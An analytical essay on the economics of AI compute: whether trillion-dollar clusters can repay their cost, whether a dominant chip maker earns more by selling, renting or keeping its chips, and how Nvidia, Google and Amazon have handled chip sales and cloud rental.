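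His case for a trillion-dollar cluster is based on wages. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and he expects AI that can take over whole jobs to earn part of that. The $350 billion a developer would need is under 2% of $20 trillion. But customers won't pay the full wage for work an AI system does. If they paid a fifth of it, the AI would have to do work worth about $1.75 trillion in wages, or 9% of the total. That share is plausible if AI systems can do most office work unsupervised, but very hard to reach if they remain tools that make employees somewhat faster.

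A government might also decide that the cluster doesn't have to repay its cost. Aschenbrenner thinks national security could justify a public project. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project and on the Apollo program peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP each, or roughly $100 billion today. A trillion-dollar cluster would cost twice that for every year it ran. Public money has been the smallest source of finance for AI data centers so far.

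### The case that it will not

Sceptics expect competition to push prices down toward cost. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, while higher usage added about $6 billion. OpenAI has also cut prices on its cheaper models and says usage rose as a result. If prices halve, usage must double to keep revenue the same, and much of the extra usage needs more chips. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell in the third quarter.

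Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit those prices. A customer can rent chips and run an open model for little more than the cost of the computing, so a developer can charge much more than that only while its own model is clearly better. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026, to good early reviews. This competition hurts developers more than cluster owners, because open models need chips too. But an owner that rents its cluster mainly to one developer is also hurt when that developer loses customers.

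More efficient software could reduce the need for computing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply, and shares in chip makers fell sharply. Spending on data centers kept growing, and Lee and Greenbaum conclude that DeepSeek's methods were not the kind of breakthrough that would change that trend. They argue more broadly that the effect of efficiency gains depends on demand. If customers want a fixed amount of AI work, cheaper computing means fewer chips, but if lower prices lead to new uses, total spending may not fall.

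AI revenue growth can stop quickly. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat for two months, largely because customers were lukewarm about GPT-6.2. Customers can change models within days, but the debt on a cluster's chips runs for about five years and the debt on its buildings for 20. To repay it, a developer has to stay near the frontier through many rounds of new models.

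### Railways and fiber

Situational Awareness cites two earlier booms as precedents for investment on this scale. Between 1841 and 1850, British investors put about 40% of a year's GDP into railways; the same share of US GDP today would be about $11 trillion. From 1996 to 2001, telecom companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars on internet infrastructure.

Britain's railways and the undersea fiber-optic cables were useful, but many of their investors lost money. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network more than doubled to about 6,000 miles. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The cables kept carrying traffic, and the new owner could charge much lower prices because it had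 paid so little for them.

The same thing could happen to an AI cluster, but the buyer would get less. Glass fiber lasts for decades, and an owner can raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. About 60% of the money in a trillion-dollar cluster would go into chips and servers that are out of date within a few years. Someone who bought the site five years after it opened would get $400 billion in buildings and power supply, but would have to spend several hundred billion more on new chips. The buildings may also become outdated. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. The power plants and grid connections would probably hold their value best, because a new owner would otherwise wait years for them.

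Two other differences favor AI investors. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than anyone used at the time, whereas AI developers in 2026 were paying extra for computing at short notice. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta could also absorb very large losses out of their other profits, which Global Crossing and most railway companies did not have. Neoclouds and developers with weak credit also lack such profits, and they are the borrowers most like the telecom companies that failed.

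## Does a dominant chip maker earn more by selling, renting or keeping its chips?

A dominant chip maker earns about as much by selling its chips as by renting them out, provided it can charge buyers what the chips are worth. Selling also brings in the money years earlier and leaves buyers with the risk that newer chips will make theirs obsolete. Renting pays better when customers can't raise the money to buy, or when cloud companies make large profits that the maker can't capture through the chip price. Keeping the chips for its own use pays better only if the maker can earn more from them than any buyer could.

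A maker that rents out its chips has to run them in data centers. One that keeps its chips uses them itself and sells only what they produce, such as answers from an AI model. A company can also combine these approaches. Google, for example, rents out some of its TPUs and runs Gemini on others.

### Why a monopolist might prefer to rent

The economic case for renting comes from Coase's *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). In his example, retold by VoxEU, an economics site, one person owns all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell part of it at a high price and stop, but after those sales, the owner can make more money by selling some of the rest at a lower price. Buyers who expect this will wait, so the owner cannot get the high price. Coase conjectured that if the seller can cut its price quickly enough, even the first price will be close to cost. A seller of durable goods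 therefore competes with the goods it has already sold and with those it will sell later.

Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, turned this idea into a formal two-period model. In an example with made-up numbers, chips cost nothing to make and last two years. A year's use of one is worth $20,000 minus $1,000 for every chip in use, because each extra chip goes to less valuable work.

| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
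|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 10 chips at $10,000 | the same 10 at $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Sell 10 and keep a promise to stop | 10 at $20,000 | none | $200,000 |
| Sell 10 with no promise | 10 at $15,000 | 5 more at $5,000 | $175,000 |
| Sell the best number with no promise | 8 at $18,000 | 6 more at $6,000 | $180,000 |

A maker that sells ten chips in the first year can earn another $25,000 by selling five more in the second. First-year buyers expect this, so for each chip they pay $10,000 for the first year's use and only $5,000 for its value afterward. Selling eight chips in the first year instead recovers some of the lost income, but not all of it. A maker that rents has no reason to add chips in the second year, because they would lower the rent on all the chips it still owns.

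According to *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990), Coase saw two other solutions. The maker can make its product less durable or promise to buy it back at a fixed price.

### Why the case is weaker for AI chips

Coase's problem arises when a seller can quickly make enough to supply the whole market, which no AI chip maker can do. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, studied a monopolist that must pay for production capacity and can add more at any time. Near the end of the market, few buyers remain, so extra capacity isn't worth its cost. Buyers know this and expect prices to fall slowly. In this model, even a tiny cost of capacity lets the seller earn at least 29.8% of the monopoly profit, where Coase had predicted almost none. For AI chips that cost is large, since more output needs more wafers, packaging and memory. Nvidia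 expected its supply to fall short of demand until at least January 2028.

Coase and Bulow assumed many small buyers, but a few hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data-center products. *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1989) shows that renting is not always more profitable than selling when the number of buyers is limited. A very large buyer can't count on the price falling while it waits, because the seller has little reason to cut the price until that buyer has bought.

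Releasing a new chip every year further weakens the case for renting. Wiley and colleagues point out that a physically durable product can have a short economic life. Engineers' slide rules would have lasted for decades, but electronic calculators made them worthless within about a year. If chips go out of date quickly, the customers who value them most soon come back for new ones, so the maker has a reason to keep prices high for them. A steady flow of new buyers has the same effect.

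Annual launches may also give a chip maker a reason to rent. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, argues that the price-cutting problem Coase described is rare in practice, because sellers can promise future prices in a contract or build a reputation for keeping them high. Promising not to improve the product is much harder. Each new chip lowers the value of the chips customers already own, so buyers pay less today if they expect a better one next year. A maker that rents bears that loss itself and considers it when deciding how soon to launch.

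That would help a maker with no competitors. Nvidia can't safely delay its next chip while AMD, Google and Amazon improve theirs, so renting would mostly leave it holding old chips. *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry* (Bucovetsky and Chilton, 1986) found that a monopolist that would otherwise rent everything does better to sell part of its output when a competitor may enter. Wiley and colleagues explain that a price war lowers the value of any machines the maker still owns, so a maker that has sold its machines is more willing to cut prices than one that rents them out, and a newcomer knows this.

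Other models also limit Bulow's result. *Leasing and Selling* shows that the better choice depends on how fast sold and leased units lose value. *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* (Purohit, 1995) finds that a maker that must work through intermediaries prefers ones that resell its product to ones that rent it out, unless it can commit to its prices. Cloud companies rent chips out, so a maker that depends on them may have some reason to open its own cloud, although Purohit used a very simple model of demand.

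### United Shoe and IBM

The two best-known American companies that refused to sell their machines both ended up under court orders to offer them for sale.

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation made shoemaking machines for American factories. The government sued it in 1947, and Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled against it in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953). United had more than 75% of the market. It offered 342 types of machine but would only lease 178 of them, including the most important ones. The leases ran for ten years. Customers paid more if they replaced a United machine with a competitor's than if they replaced it with another United machine. A "full capacity" clause also let United charge customers who used a competitor's machine for work that a United machine could do. The leases included repairs, which left little business for independent repair firms.

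Wyzanski ordered United to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, limit leases to five years, drop the full capacity clause and charge separately for repairs. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in a single sentence in *United Shoe Machinery Corp. v. United States* (1954). After a further case in the 1960s, United agreed to sell assets until it had only a third of the market.

Coase's theory explains United's conduct poorly. A maker that wants to reassure customers it won't flood the market should prefer short leases, but United's were long, partly because its customers had asked for longer ones. Demand for shoe machinery was also steady. Wiley and colleagues think leasing was mostly efficient. It let small shoemakers start without much capital, and because the rent rose with the number of shoes made, United shared the risk of a bad year. Every shoe manufacturer in the court's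 sample of 45 preferred to lease. Blair and Boylston Herndon (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, also concluded that United's practices largely helped competition. Economists disagree about whether a monopolist can exclude competitors cheaply through its contracts, but the case is weak evidence that renting brings a monopolist extra profit.

IBM's case is closer to AI chips. In a complaint dated January 21, 1952, the government alleged that IBM leased its tabulating machines, which processed data on punched cards, and refused to sell them, according to a later Department of Justice filing. IBM settled in 1956 by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. It had to sell new machines and, for a limited period, offer to sell customers the machines they were already leasing. The terms of sale could not be substantially better for IBM than its lease terms.

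The decree also covered a business much like a chip maker's own cloud. IBM could sell computing services only through a separate subsidiary, which paid the same retail prices for equipment as IBM's other customers, including competing service companies, according to *U.S. Will Not Fight I.B.M. on Court Ruling*. The computer-industry writer Hesh Wiener credits the decree with creating independent firms that leased and traded IBM equipment. Judge Griesa, who ended the decree's remaining parts, noted that IBM's duty to sell computers on terms comparable to its leases was still in force after January 1996.

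Most IBM customers kept renting at first after they gained the option to buy in 1956. The pace of technology had more effect. In 1964 IBM's treasurer suggested refusing to rent out its new System/360 computers, so that customers would bear the risk of obsolescence. IBM rejected the idea because competitors would still have offered rentals. By the 1970s technology was changing so fast that IBM decided to sell, fearing that the machines it owned would suddenly lose most of their value. A company that releases new chips every year has the same reason to sell them rather than keep owning them.

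### Can the chip price collect the whole profit?

The simplest argument for selling is that a monopolist needs to control only one stage of production to collect the profit from all of them. If a cloud company can earn $80,500 from a chip after paying its other costs, a monopolist can charge $80,500 for the chip. Opening its own cloud would not increase its profit unless it could run one more cheaply than its customers can. Economists at the University of Chicago used similar reasoning in the 1950s and later to argue that companies like United Shoe had little to gain from shutting out competitors.

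Models of foreclosure by the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole show how the argument can fail. Foreclosure means denying competitors an input they need, or supplying it on worse terms. The maker faces the problem Coase described, except that it harms other customers buying at the same time.

With the made-up demand from before, over a single year, the chips can earn at most $100,000 in total, from ten chips at $10,000 each. Suppose the maker sells five chips to each of two cloud companies and charges each company $50,000. Once the first has signed, the maker can privately offer the second seven chips. With 12 chips in use, each earns $8,000, so the second company takes in $56,000 and can pay more for its order, while the first takes in only $40,000. A cloud company that suspects such deals will refuse to pay $50,000. If every company expects the maker to strike the best private deal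 with each of the others, the maker earns less as the number of companies grows.

| Cloud companies buying | Chips in use | Rent per chip | Most the maker can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 16 | $4,000 | $64,000 |
| 9 | 18 | $2,000 | $36,000 |

A maker with its own cloud could run ten chips itself, supply nobody else and collect the full $100,000. It would then profit from foreclosure even though it already had a monopoly. Without a cloud, public prices or a contract that promises every buyer the same terms would also help protect that profit. A shortage has a similar effect, because it leaves the maker no spare chips for secret deals. Nvidia's motive for foreclosure is therefore weak while supply is short and will become stronger when supply catches up.

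Selling can also earn less than renting if customers value chips very differently. A maker that sells chips to a university for less than it charges an AI developer has to stop the university from reselling them. Renters have no chips to resell, so the maker can charge each customer a different rate. Customers who buy Nvidia's chips can also use what they earn to design their own, and a maker might give up some income now to slow them down. Wiley and colleagues cite the aluminum producer Alcoa, which bought promises from power companies not to supply its competitors, as a sign that the Chicago argument doesn't always hold.

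### One chip, three ways

Lee and Greenbaum published inputs in May 2026 that can be used to compare selling, renting and keeping one Nvidia Rubin GPU. In this example, the cloud company borrows at 8%, replaces the chip after five years and spreads the cost of the building and power plant over 15 years.

| Cost to a cloud company | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPU with its share of the server | $80,500 | $20,160 |
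| Building | $45,000 | $5,260 |
| Power plant | $9,000 | $1,050 |
| Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour | | $1,890 |
| Total | $134,500 | $28,360 |

Staff and repairs would add to this cost. The company breaks even at $3.24 an hour if it rents the GPU out all the time, or $4.05 if it does so 80% of the time. Nvidia says its cloud customers are using their chips fully, so 80% is a cautious assumption.

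At a 75% gross margin, the GPU and server cost about $20,100 to make. That probably understates the cost, since other companies supply part of the server at lower margins. If Nvidia sells them, it earns about $60,400 at once. If it rents the GPU out instead, it spends about $74,100 on production, the building and the power plant before it earns anything.

If Nvidia rents out the GPU at the cloud company's break-even price, it has $20,160 a year left after the other costs, for five years. At 8% interest, that is worth $80,500 today, the same as the sale price, so Nvidia's profit is again $60,400. In a competitive cloud market, the maker therefore gains nothing by renting, and it receives its money over five years instead of at once.

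The estimate of profit from keeping the chip assumes that Nvidia runs an AI model business as successful as Anthropic's. In the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its revenue. At that ratio, $28,360 of computing would support about $48,900 of revenue a year. The profit range in the table runs from Anthropic's small operating loss that quarter to its 15% adjusted profit.

| | Sell | Rent | Keep |
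|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $60,400 received | $74,100 spent | $74,100 spent, plus the cost of a model |
| Revenue per year | none | $28,360 | ~$48,900 |
| Profit in today's money | $60,400 | $60,400 | $54,000–90,000 |
| Profit if rents fall 24% a year | $60,400 | $20,500 | uncertain |

The range for keeping the chip is optimistic, because few companies have done as well as Anthropic, and OpenAI did much worse.

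The last row shows the risk that a sale passes on to the buyer if rents fall as fast as the price of new computing power. Cloud companies that expect such a fall will charge more at first, and would need about $6.25 an hour in the first year to break even. If the maker rents out its chips at 80% use, each extra dollar an hour adds about $28,000 to its profit over five years. A drop from 80% to 60% use at $4.05 an hour reduces that profit by about the same amount.

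### Do clouds earn five dollars for each dollar spent?

In 2024 the data-center news site DCD reported Nvidia's claim that cloud companies earn back five dollars over four years for every dollar they spend on GPUs. If that were generally true, Nvidia would be giving cloud companies most of the value of its chips.

If the claim held for the Rubin example, the GPU would bring in $402,500 over four years, or about $14.40 an hour at 80% use. That is more than three times the break-even price if rents hold steady, and more than twice the price a cloud company would need if it expected rents to fall by 24% a year. At such rates, a cloud company could pay Nvidia about $306,000 for the GPU, nearly four times its price, and still earn 8% on its money, so buyers competing for scarce chips would already have bid the price up.

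The claim is less extreme if the dollar covers only the GPU. Bernstein estimates that GPUs are 39% of a data center's cost, so each dollar spent on GPUs comes with about $1.56 of other spending. Getting $5 back on $2.56, before interest and electricity, is still a very good return.

Nvidia's sales suggest that the average return is much lower. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold about $108 billion of data-center products. To return five times their price over four years, those products would have to bring in about $134 billion a year, slightly more than the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because many of the chips run advertising, search and other companies' products, and some of the sales were networking equipment. But a full year of sales at that rate would have to bring in $538 billion a year. The claim may have held for some chips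 during the shortage of 2024, but it can't be right for the industry as a whole.

### What a chip maker gains by selling

The cash requirement alone makes renting out all its chips impractical for Nvidia. At Rubin prices, its October-quarter sales equal about 1.3 million GPUs, which would need 4 GW of IT power. The buildings and power plants would cost about $72 billion, more than Nvidia's net income for the quarter, and it would have earned little of that income if it had rented out the chips instead of selling them. A year's output would need about 16 GW of IT power, while the whole United States planned to add 12 GW of data centers in 2026.

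Renting would also make Nvidia a competitor of the hyperscalers, its largest customers, several of which design their own chips. DCD judged that renting GPUs directly would risk alienating these customers and would require Nvidia to spend tens of billions of dollars. A hyperscaler that lost cloud business to Nvidia would have a strong reason to move to its own chips faster.

Nvidia gets some of the rent through its revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds, while the neocloud still has to finance the building and buy the chips.

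### Would the maker stop selling if AI could do the work?

If AI systems could do enough valuable work without human help to make a chip worth far more than it costs today, a maker might prefer to keep its chips and sell the work. *Nvidia doesn't just sell shovels*, a short forum post, argues that if every company had equally good models and data, only computing power would be scarce, and Nvidia might want to lead the race itself. The author rates the argument as only "a tad above shower thoughts" and thinks it rather unlikely that Nvidia would cut off its customers and race ahead.

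A chip's high value alone is not a reason to stop selling it. If a Rubin GPU could do work worth $200,000 a year, it would be worth about $770,000 to a buyer that kept it for five years. Nvidia could charge that much, nearly ten times the current price, and leave the buyer to find a building and customers. Keeping the chip would be better for Nvidia only if it could not collect that price.

Nvidia probably couldn't collect $770,000 per GPU from every buyer. At that price, the 1.3 million GPUs it produces in a quarter would cost about $1 trillion, half of what all American companies raised from investment-grade bonds in the past year. Buyers could not borrow that much every quarter. The natural response would be for Nvidia to take payment as the chips brought in money, through rent or a share of revenue, and neither requires it to have its own AI model.

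Keeping the chips makes more sense if they are worth more to one owner than split among many. One owner with most of the world's new chips might improve its models faster than many smaller owners could, and then no single buyer would bid as much as the chips were worth to the maker. The maker might also fear that its customers would use AI to design better chips and put it out of business. For either reason, it might stop selling even at very high prices. Both reasons depend on AI greatly speeding up research, and on the maker believing it early enough to act.

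Nvidia could not act alone, however, because it has no chip factories and relies on suppliers. If finished chips became that valuable, TSMC could raise its prices or give its capacity to AMD and Google, and SK Hynix could do the same with memory. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a supply chain with a single company at each of five levels, any of which could slow the others down. A company that controls several levels can act alone much more easily. Google controls more of them than Nvidia does, since it has chips, data centers, a cloud and models, but it still depends on foundries and memory makers.

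Nvidia also needs its sales to pay its suppliers. It owes them $203 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, about three times its net income in the October quarter. Nearly all of that income comes from chips it would no longer be selling.

If Nvidia stopped selling chips, its customers could also turn to other suppliers. Anthropic's largest site runs on Amazon's chips, and OpenAI has a deal for up to 6 GW of AMD's. Amazon and AMD could raise prices and expand. They couldn't replace Nvidia's output within a year or two, because they use the same foundry and memory makers, but they could use the capacity that Nvidia stopped ordering. Nvidia would meanwhile need gigawatts of power and a model that could compete with its former customers' models. It has trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but it isn't a frontier developer.

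Antitrust law would be a slower obstacle. In *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. AI Impacts notes that courts are often more tolerant of a company that expands into its customers' business than of one that buys its competitors. Running a cloud or a model would therefore be easier to defend than cutting off customers. Cases also take years, as the government needed about six to win its 1947 case against United Shoe and about four to settle with IBM. If AI were improving fast enough to make withholding chips worthwhile, a court order might come too late to matter, though the government could use emergency powers or export rules instead.

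A dominant chip maker would more plausibly favor its own cloud than stop selling chips entirely. It could give its own cloud the first chips of each generation, or sell to other clouds on worse terms, and still earn most of its income from sales. Customers would find this favoritism harder to prove and easier to tolerate than a complete stop.

### What would tip the choice

A maker should rent more when customers have profitable work for the chips but can't borrow enough to buy them. The weakest neoclouds already pay around 16% on unsecured bonds, about twice the rate in the Rubin example, so a maker that can borrow cheaply has an advantage in owning the chips. A maker should also rent more if cloud companies keep charging well above their costs after the shortage ends, because its chip price is then too low to capture that profit. A maker with spare data centers and power can start renting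 sooner than one that has to build them.

Keeping the chips is more profitable only if the maker's own models earn more per chip than the models of the developers that would otherwise buy or rent them. Google can meet this condition for some of its TPUs because Gemini runs in products that already have billions of users. Nvidia would have to build or buy such a business, and it would lose customers in the process.

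Selling quickly becomes safer, however, as competitors' chips improve. If a hyperscaler's own chips came close to Nvidia's in cost and speed, Nvidia would have less power to set its price, and owning a large rental fleet would expose it to falling rents. An expected fall in demand also favors selling, because the maker is paid before rents drop.

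## Which chip makers sell hardware, which sell cloud access, and which have switched?

Nvidia and AMD sell their AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft keep theirs in their own data centers and rent out access, while Google and Cerebras, a smaller American maker, do both. Several makers have changed course since 2023. Nvidia opened a cloud service that year but had mostly withdrawn it from outside customers by late 2025. Groq, a start-up, stopped selling cards in 2024 and sold cloud access instead. Google had only rented out its data-center TPUs, but in 2026 it began delivering them to customers' own buildings.

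### Nvidia's cloud inside other companies' clouds

Nvidia launched DGX Cloud in March 2023. Customers rented Nvidia servers with Nvidia's software installed and could ask Nvidia's engineers for help. Nvidia housed the servers in other companies' data centers rather than building its own for the service. DCD reported in 2024 that cloud companies leased the servers from Nvidia and ran them, while Nvidia found the customers and set the price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*, Nvidia also rented GPUs from neoclouds such as CoreWeave and sublet them.

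Google, Microsoft and Oracle agreed early on to host Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Amazon held out until December 2023, then agreed to a deployment of 16,384 GPUs. The hosts had reason to be cautious, because the service let Nvidia deal directly with businesses that would otherwise have dealt only with the hosts. None of them promoted it on their own websites. Nvidia's commitments to buy cloud services, which included DGX Cloud, still rose from $4.5 billion in January 2024 to at least $9 billion in May.

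At launch, Nvidia charged $36,999 a month for one instance, a server with eight GPUs, or about $6.30 per GPU-hour. By Lee and Greenbaum's figures, a cloud company could break even on Nvidia's much newer and more expensive Rubin GPU at about $4 an hour. Customers paid the premium because they couldn't easily get GPUs elsewhere. Then supply improved, and Amazon cut its rental prices for H100s and A100s by up to 45%.

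In the summer of 2025 Nvidia stopped attributing its multibillion-dollar cloud commitments to DGX Cloud in its results, and an insider told The Information that most of the capacity was now used for Nvidia's own research. Nvidia later moved the DGX Cloud team into its engineering division, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort*. Its engineers use the service to develop AI models and to test software and new GPUs. Nvidia turned to Lepton for outside customers. Lepton is a marketplace, launched in 2025, that sends customers' work to GPUs that other companies own and rent out. Amazon and Microsoft were due to join it. Nvidia doesn't have to lease that capacity first, so it doesn't pay for idle GPUs.

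High prices are the simplest explanation for the retreat, but Nvidia could probably have lowered them. It rented 18,000 of its own GPUs from one operator for $1.5 billion over four years, or about $2.40 per GPU-hour. The GPU models may differ, and DGX Cloud's price included software and support, but that price was far enough above $2.40 to leave room for a large discount. Other weaknesses were that the service didn't always work well with customers' existing cloud tools and that Nvidia shared responsibility for support with its hosts.

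Easier supply explains the timing better. Customers had less reason to pay extra for DGX Cloud in 2025, when they could rent the same GPUs from a hyperscaler. But easier supply doesn't explain why Nvidia has stayed out since. GPUs were scarce again by August 2026, so if DGX Cloud had been only a way to profit from a shortage, Nvidia would have had reason to bring it back. Instead, Nvidia signed its revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds, which own the GPUs and deal with the customers.

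Conflict with customers best fits Nvidia's retreat from DGX Cloud. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Losing 4% of a year's sales at that rate would cost Nvidia more revenue than the $9 billion of cloud commitments it reported in 2024. The reports of the retreat rely on unnamed insiders, and the motive is an inference from Nvidia's interests. Hyperscalers were also designing their own chips before DGX Cloud existed, so closing it could not have stopped them, though it removed one reason to move faster.

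### Google's TPUs leave Google's data centers

Google began using TPUs in its own data centers in about 2015 and started renting them out in 2018. For the next eight years, customers could use data-center TPUs only through Google's cloud. Then, on April 29, 2026, in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said Google would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". He mentioned demand from AI labs, financial trading firms and users of high-performance computing.

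Over the following six months the sales went from signed contracts to a noticeable part of Google Cloud's growth.

| Earnings call | Google Cloud revenue in the quarter | Growth in a year | Contracted backlog | TPU hardware sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $462 billion | Announced, with contracts in the backlog |
| July 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $514 billion | First deliveries |
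| October 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $561 billion | A "meaningful contributor" to growth |

The backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but Google has not yet earned. Hardware sales helped the backlog nearly double in the first quarter, but most of it is ordinary cloud contracts. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, expected Google to record a small part of the hardware revenue in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

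Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* attributed part of Google Cloud's 82% growth reported in July to the first TPU deliveries. Their effect must have been small, because Ashkenazi said that growth had "accelerated meaningfully even after excluding" TPU sales, as Tunguz noted. The contribution was larger by October, but Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that Google Cloud Platform, its main rental and software business, still brought in the vast majority of the quarter's revenue (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

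Google sells complete TPU systems, which combine the chips with storage, optical networking and the compiler, the program that translates a customer's code into instructions for the chip. Kurian said that more than 100 significant TPU customers had started on Google's cloud, and he expected many of them to buy systems as well. Renting TPUs by the hour in the cloud lets a company learn to program them before it spends billions on its own.

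### The buyers and the middlemen

Anthropic is the best-known buyer, although its models compete with Google's Gemini. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and has them manufactured. In December 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU racks from Broadcom. Anthropic was therefore buying TPU hardware before Google announced its own sales. It has also agreed to take several more gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Google owns shares in Anthropic and guarantees leases on some of the sites where Anthropic will use TPUs, so these sales depend partly on Google's money and credit.

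It is less clear whether Meta will buy TPUs or only rent them. In November 2025 The Information reported that Meta was discussing buying TPUs for its own data centers from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had a multibillion-dollar contract to rent TPUs in Google's cloud. Meta designs its own chips and buys from Nvidia and AMD, so renting lets it test another supplier before installing the hardware in its own data centers.

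Google is also putting TPUs into other companies' clouds. In October 2026 Oracle announced that it would offer them from 2027, which would make it the first hyperscaler outside Google to do so. Oracle will provide the power, cooling and data-center networking. It is unclear whether it will buy the chips or house chips that Google owns. Buying them would require a lot of new debt, which matters to Oracle's lenders because its credit rating is already one notch above junk. The companies have not disclosed prices or capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

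According to ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU*, the investment firm Blackstone is working with Google on a US cloud company that will rent out TPUs and may open before Oracle's service. Kurian also named Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider, as an outlet for TPU systems. In these deals the final customer still rents computing time, but a company other than Google can pay for the building and deal with the grid operator.

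### Why sell chips during a shortage?

Google was short of computing capacity when it started selling TPUs. Pichai said on a call in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. On the same call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked how Google could price TPUs for sale when it earned such good returns from using them in its own cloud.

Pichai answered that some customers want the hardware on their own premises, giving trading firms as his main example and saying that some frontier AI labs want it too. He added that larger production volumes lower Google's costs and help it pay for the next generation of chips. Kurian said in October that Google sells chips to reach customers its own cloud could not. When Google announced the Oracle deal, it also argued that demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can house.

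That last reason is persuasive if Google is shorter of buildings and power than of chips. A TPU earns nothing until it is installed in a powered building, and a buyer with its own site can supply one. If chips were the main shortage, each sale would take away a chip that Google could have rented out for years.

Google's purchases of computing suggest that buildings and power are a large part of the problem. In July Ashkenazi said that Google would use more capacity from other companies as "a bridging strategy" until it had built enough of its own. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the call, lists SpaceX as one of the suppliers. SpaceX's large AI data centers run on Nvidia GPUs, so Google is probably renting a competitor's chips while it sells its own. But rented capacity includes chips as well as buildings, so renting would also help a company that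 was short of chips. Google accepts that this capacity is expensive in the short run, and in October it warned that renting more of it would reduce its cloud margin in the fourth quarter.

Selling also needs much less capital than renting. Nowak estimated in August that Google would sell 3.2 GW of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, at a 30% gross margin, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That is about $26 billion per gigawatt, the same as Epoch AI's figure for servers and networking.

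At that margin, a gigawatt of systems costs Google about $18 billion to supply. To rent them out, it would also have to spend about $12 billion per gigawatt on buildings, land and utility works. Renting out all 3.2 GW would therefore tie up about $97 billion before any rent came in, roughly half of Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026. If Google sold the systems instead, it would make a gross profit of about $25 billion within the year but give up years of rent.

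A margin of 30% is less than half of Nvidia's 75% on data-center GPUs. Google may need a low price to persuade buyers to learn a new kind of chip, and it has to pay Broadcom for its part in the work. Nowak's total of $84 billion for all of 2027 would also be less than the roughly $108 billion of data-center products that Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2026.

The sales still tie up cash, because Google buys components and builds the systems months before customers pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash and it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. TPU inventory and a $5.2 billion European Commission fine both reduced free cash flow. Kurian said signed contracts covered all the TPU inventory, according to NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Google's risk is therefore mostly that a buyer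 pays late or fails.

Google has also worked to make TPUs easier to use for companies without TPU specialists. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework developed around Nvidia's GPUs, while Google's researchers mainly use a framework called JAX. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's software supported both and let customers move work between GPUs and TPUs. In October, Google released TorchTPU, its PyTorch software for TPUs, as open source. The release came after the first hardware deliveries, so it can't have caused them. The first buyers had enough engineers to manage without TorchTPU, and it matters more for later buyers.

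Pichai said in April and again in July that Google allocates computing to frontier model development first. Google then plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud, and hardware sales to outside buyers compete with them for what remains.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon designed two AI chips, Trainium mainly for training and Inferentia for inference, and rents them to customers through its cloud. Anthropic is the largest user, and its New Carlisle campus runs on Trainium. In December 2025 Amazon added AI Factories, a service that installs its equipment, including Trainium, in a customer's own data center. The customer supplies the space and power, while Amazon pays for, owns and operates the machines and can take them back. This meets some of the demand that Google meets by selling TPUs, since a bank or government can keep its data on its own premises.

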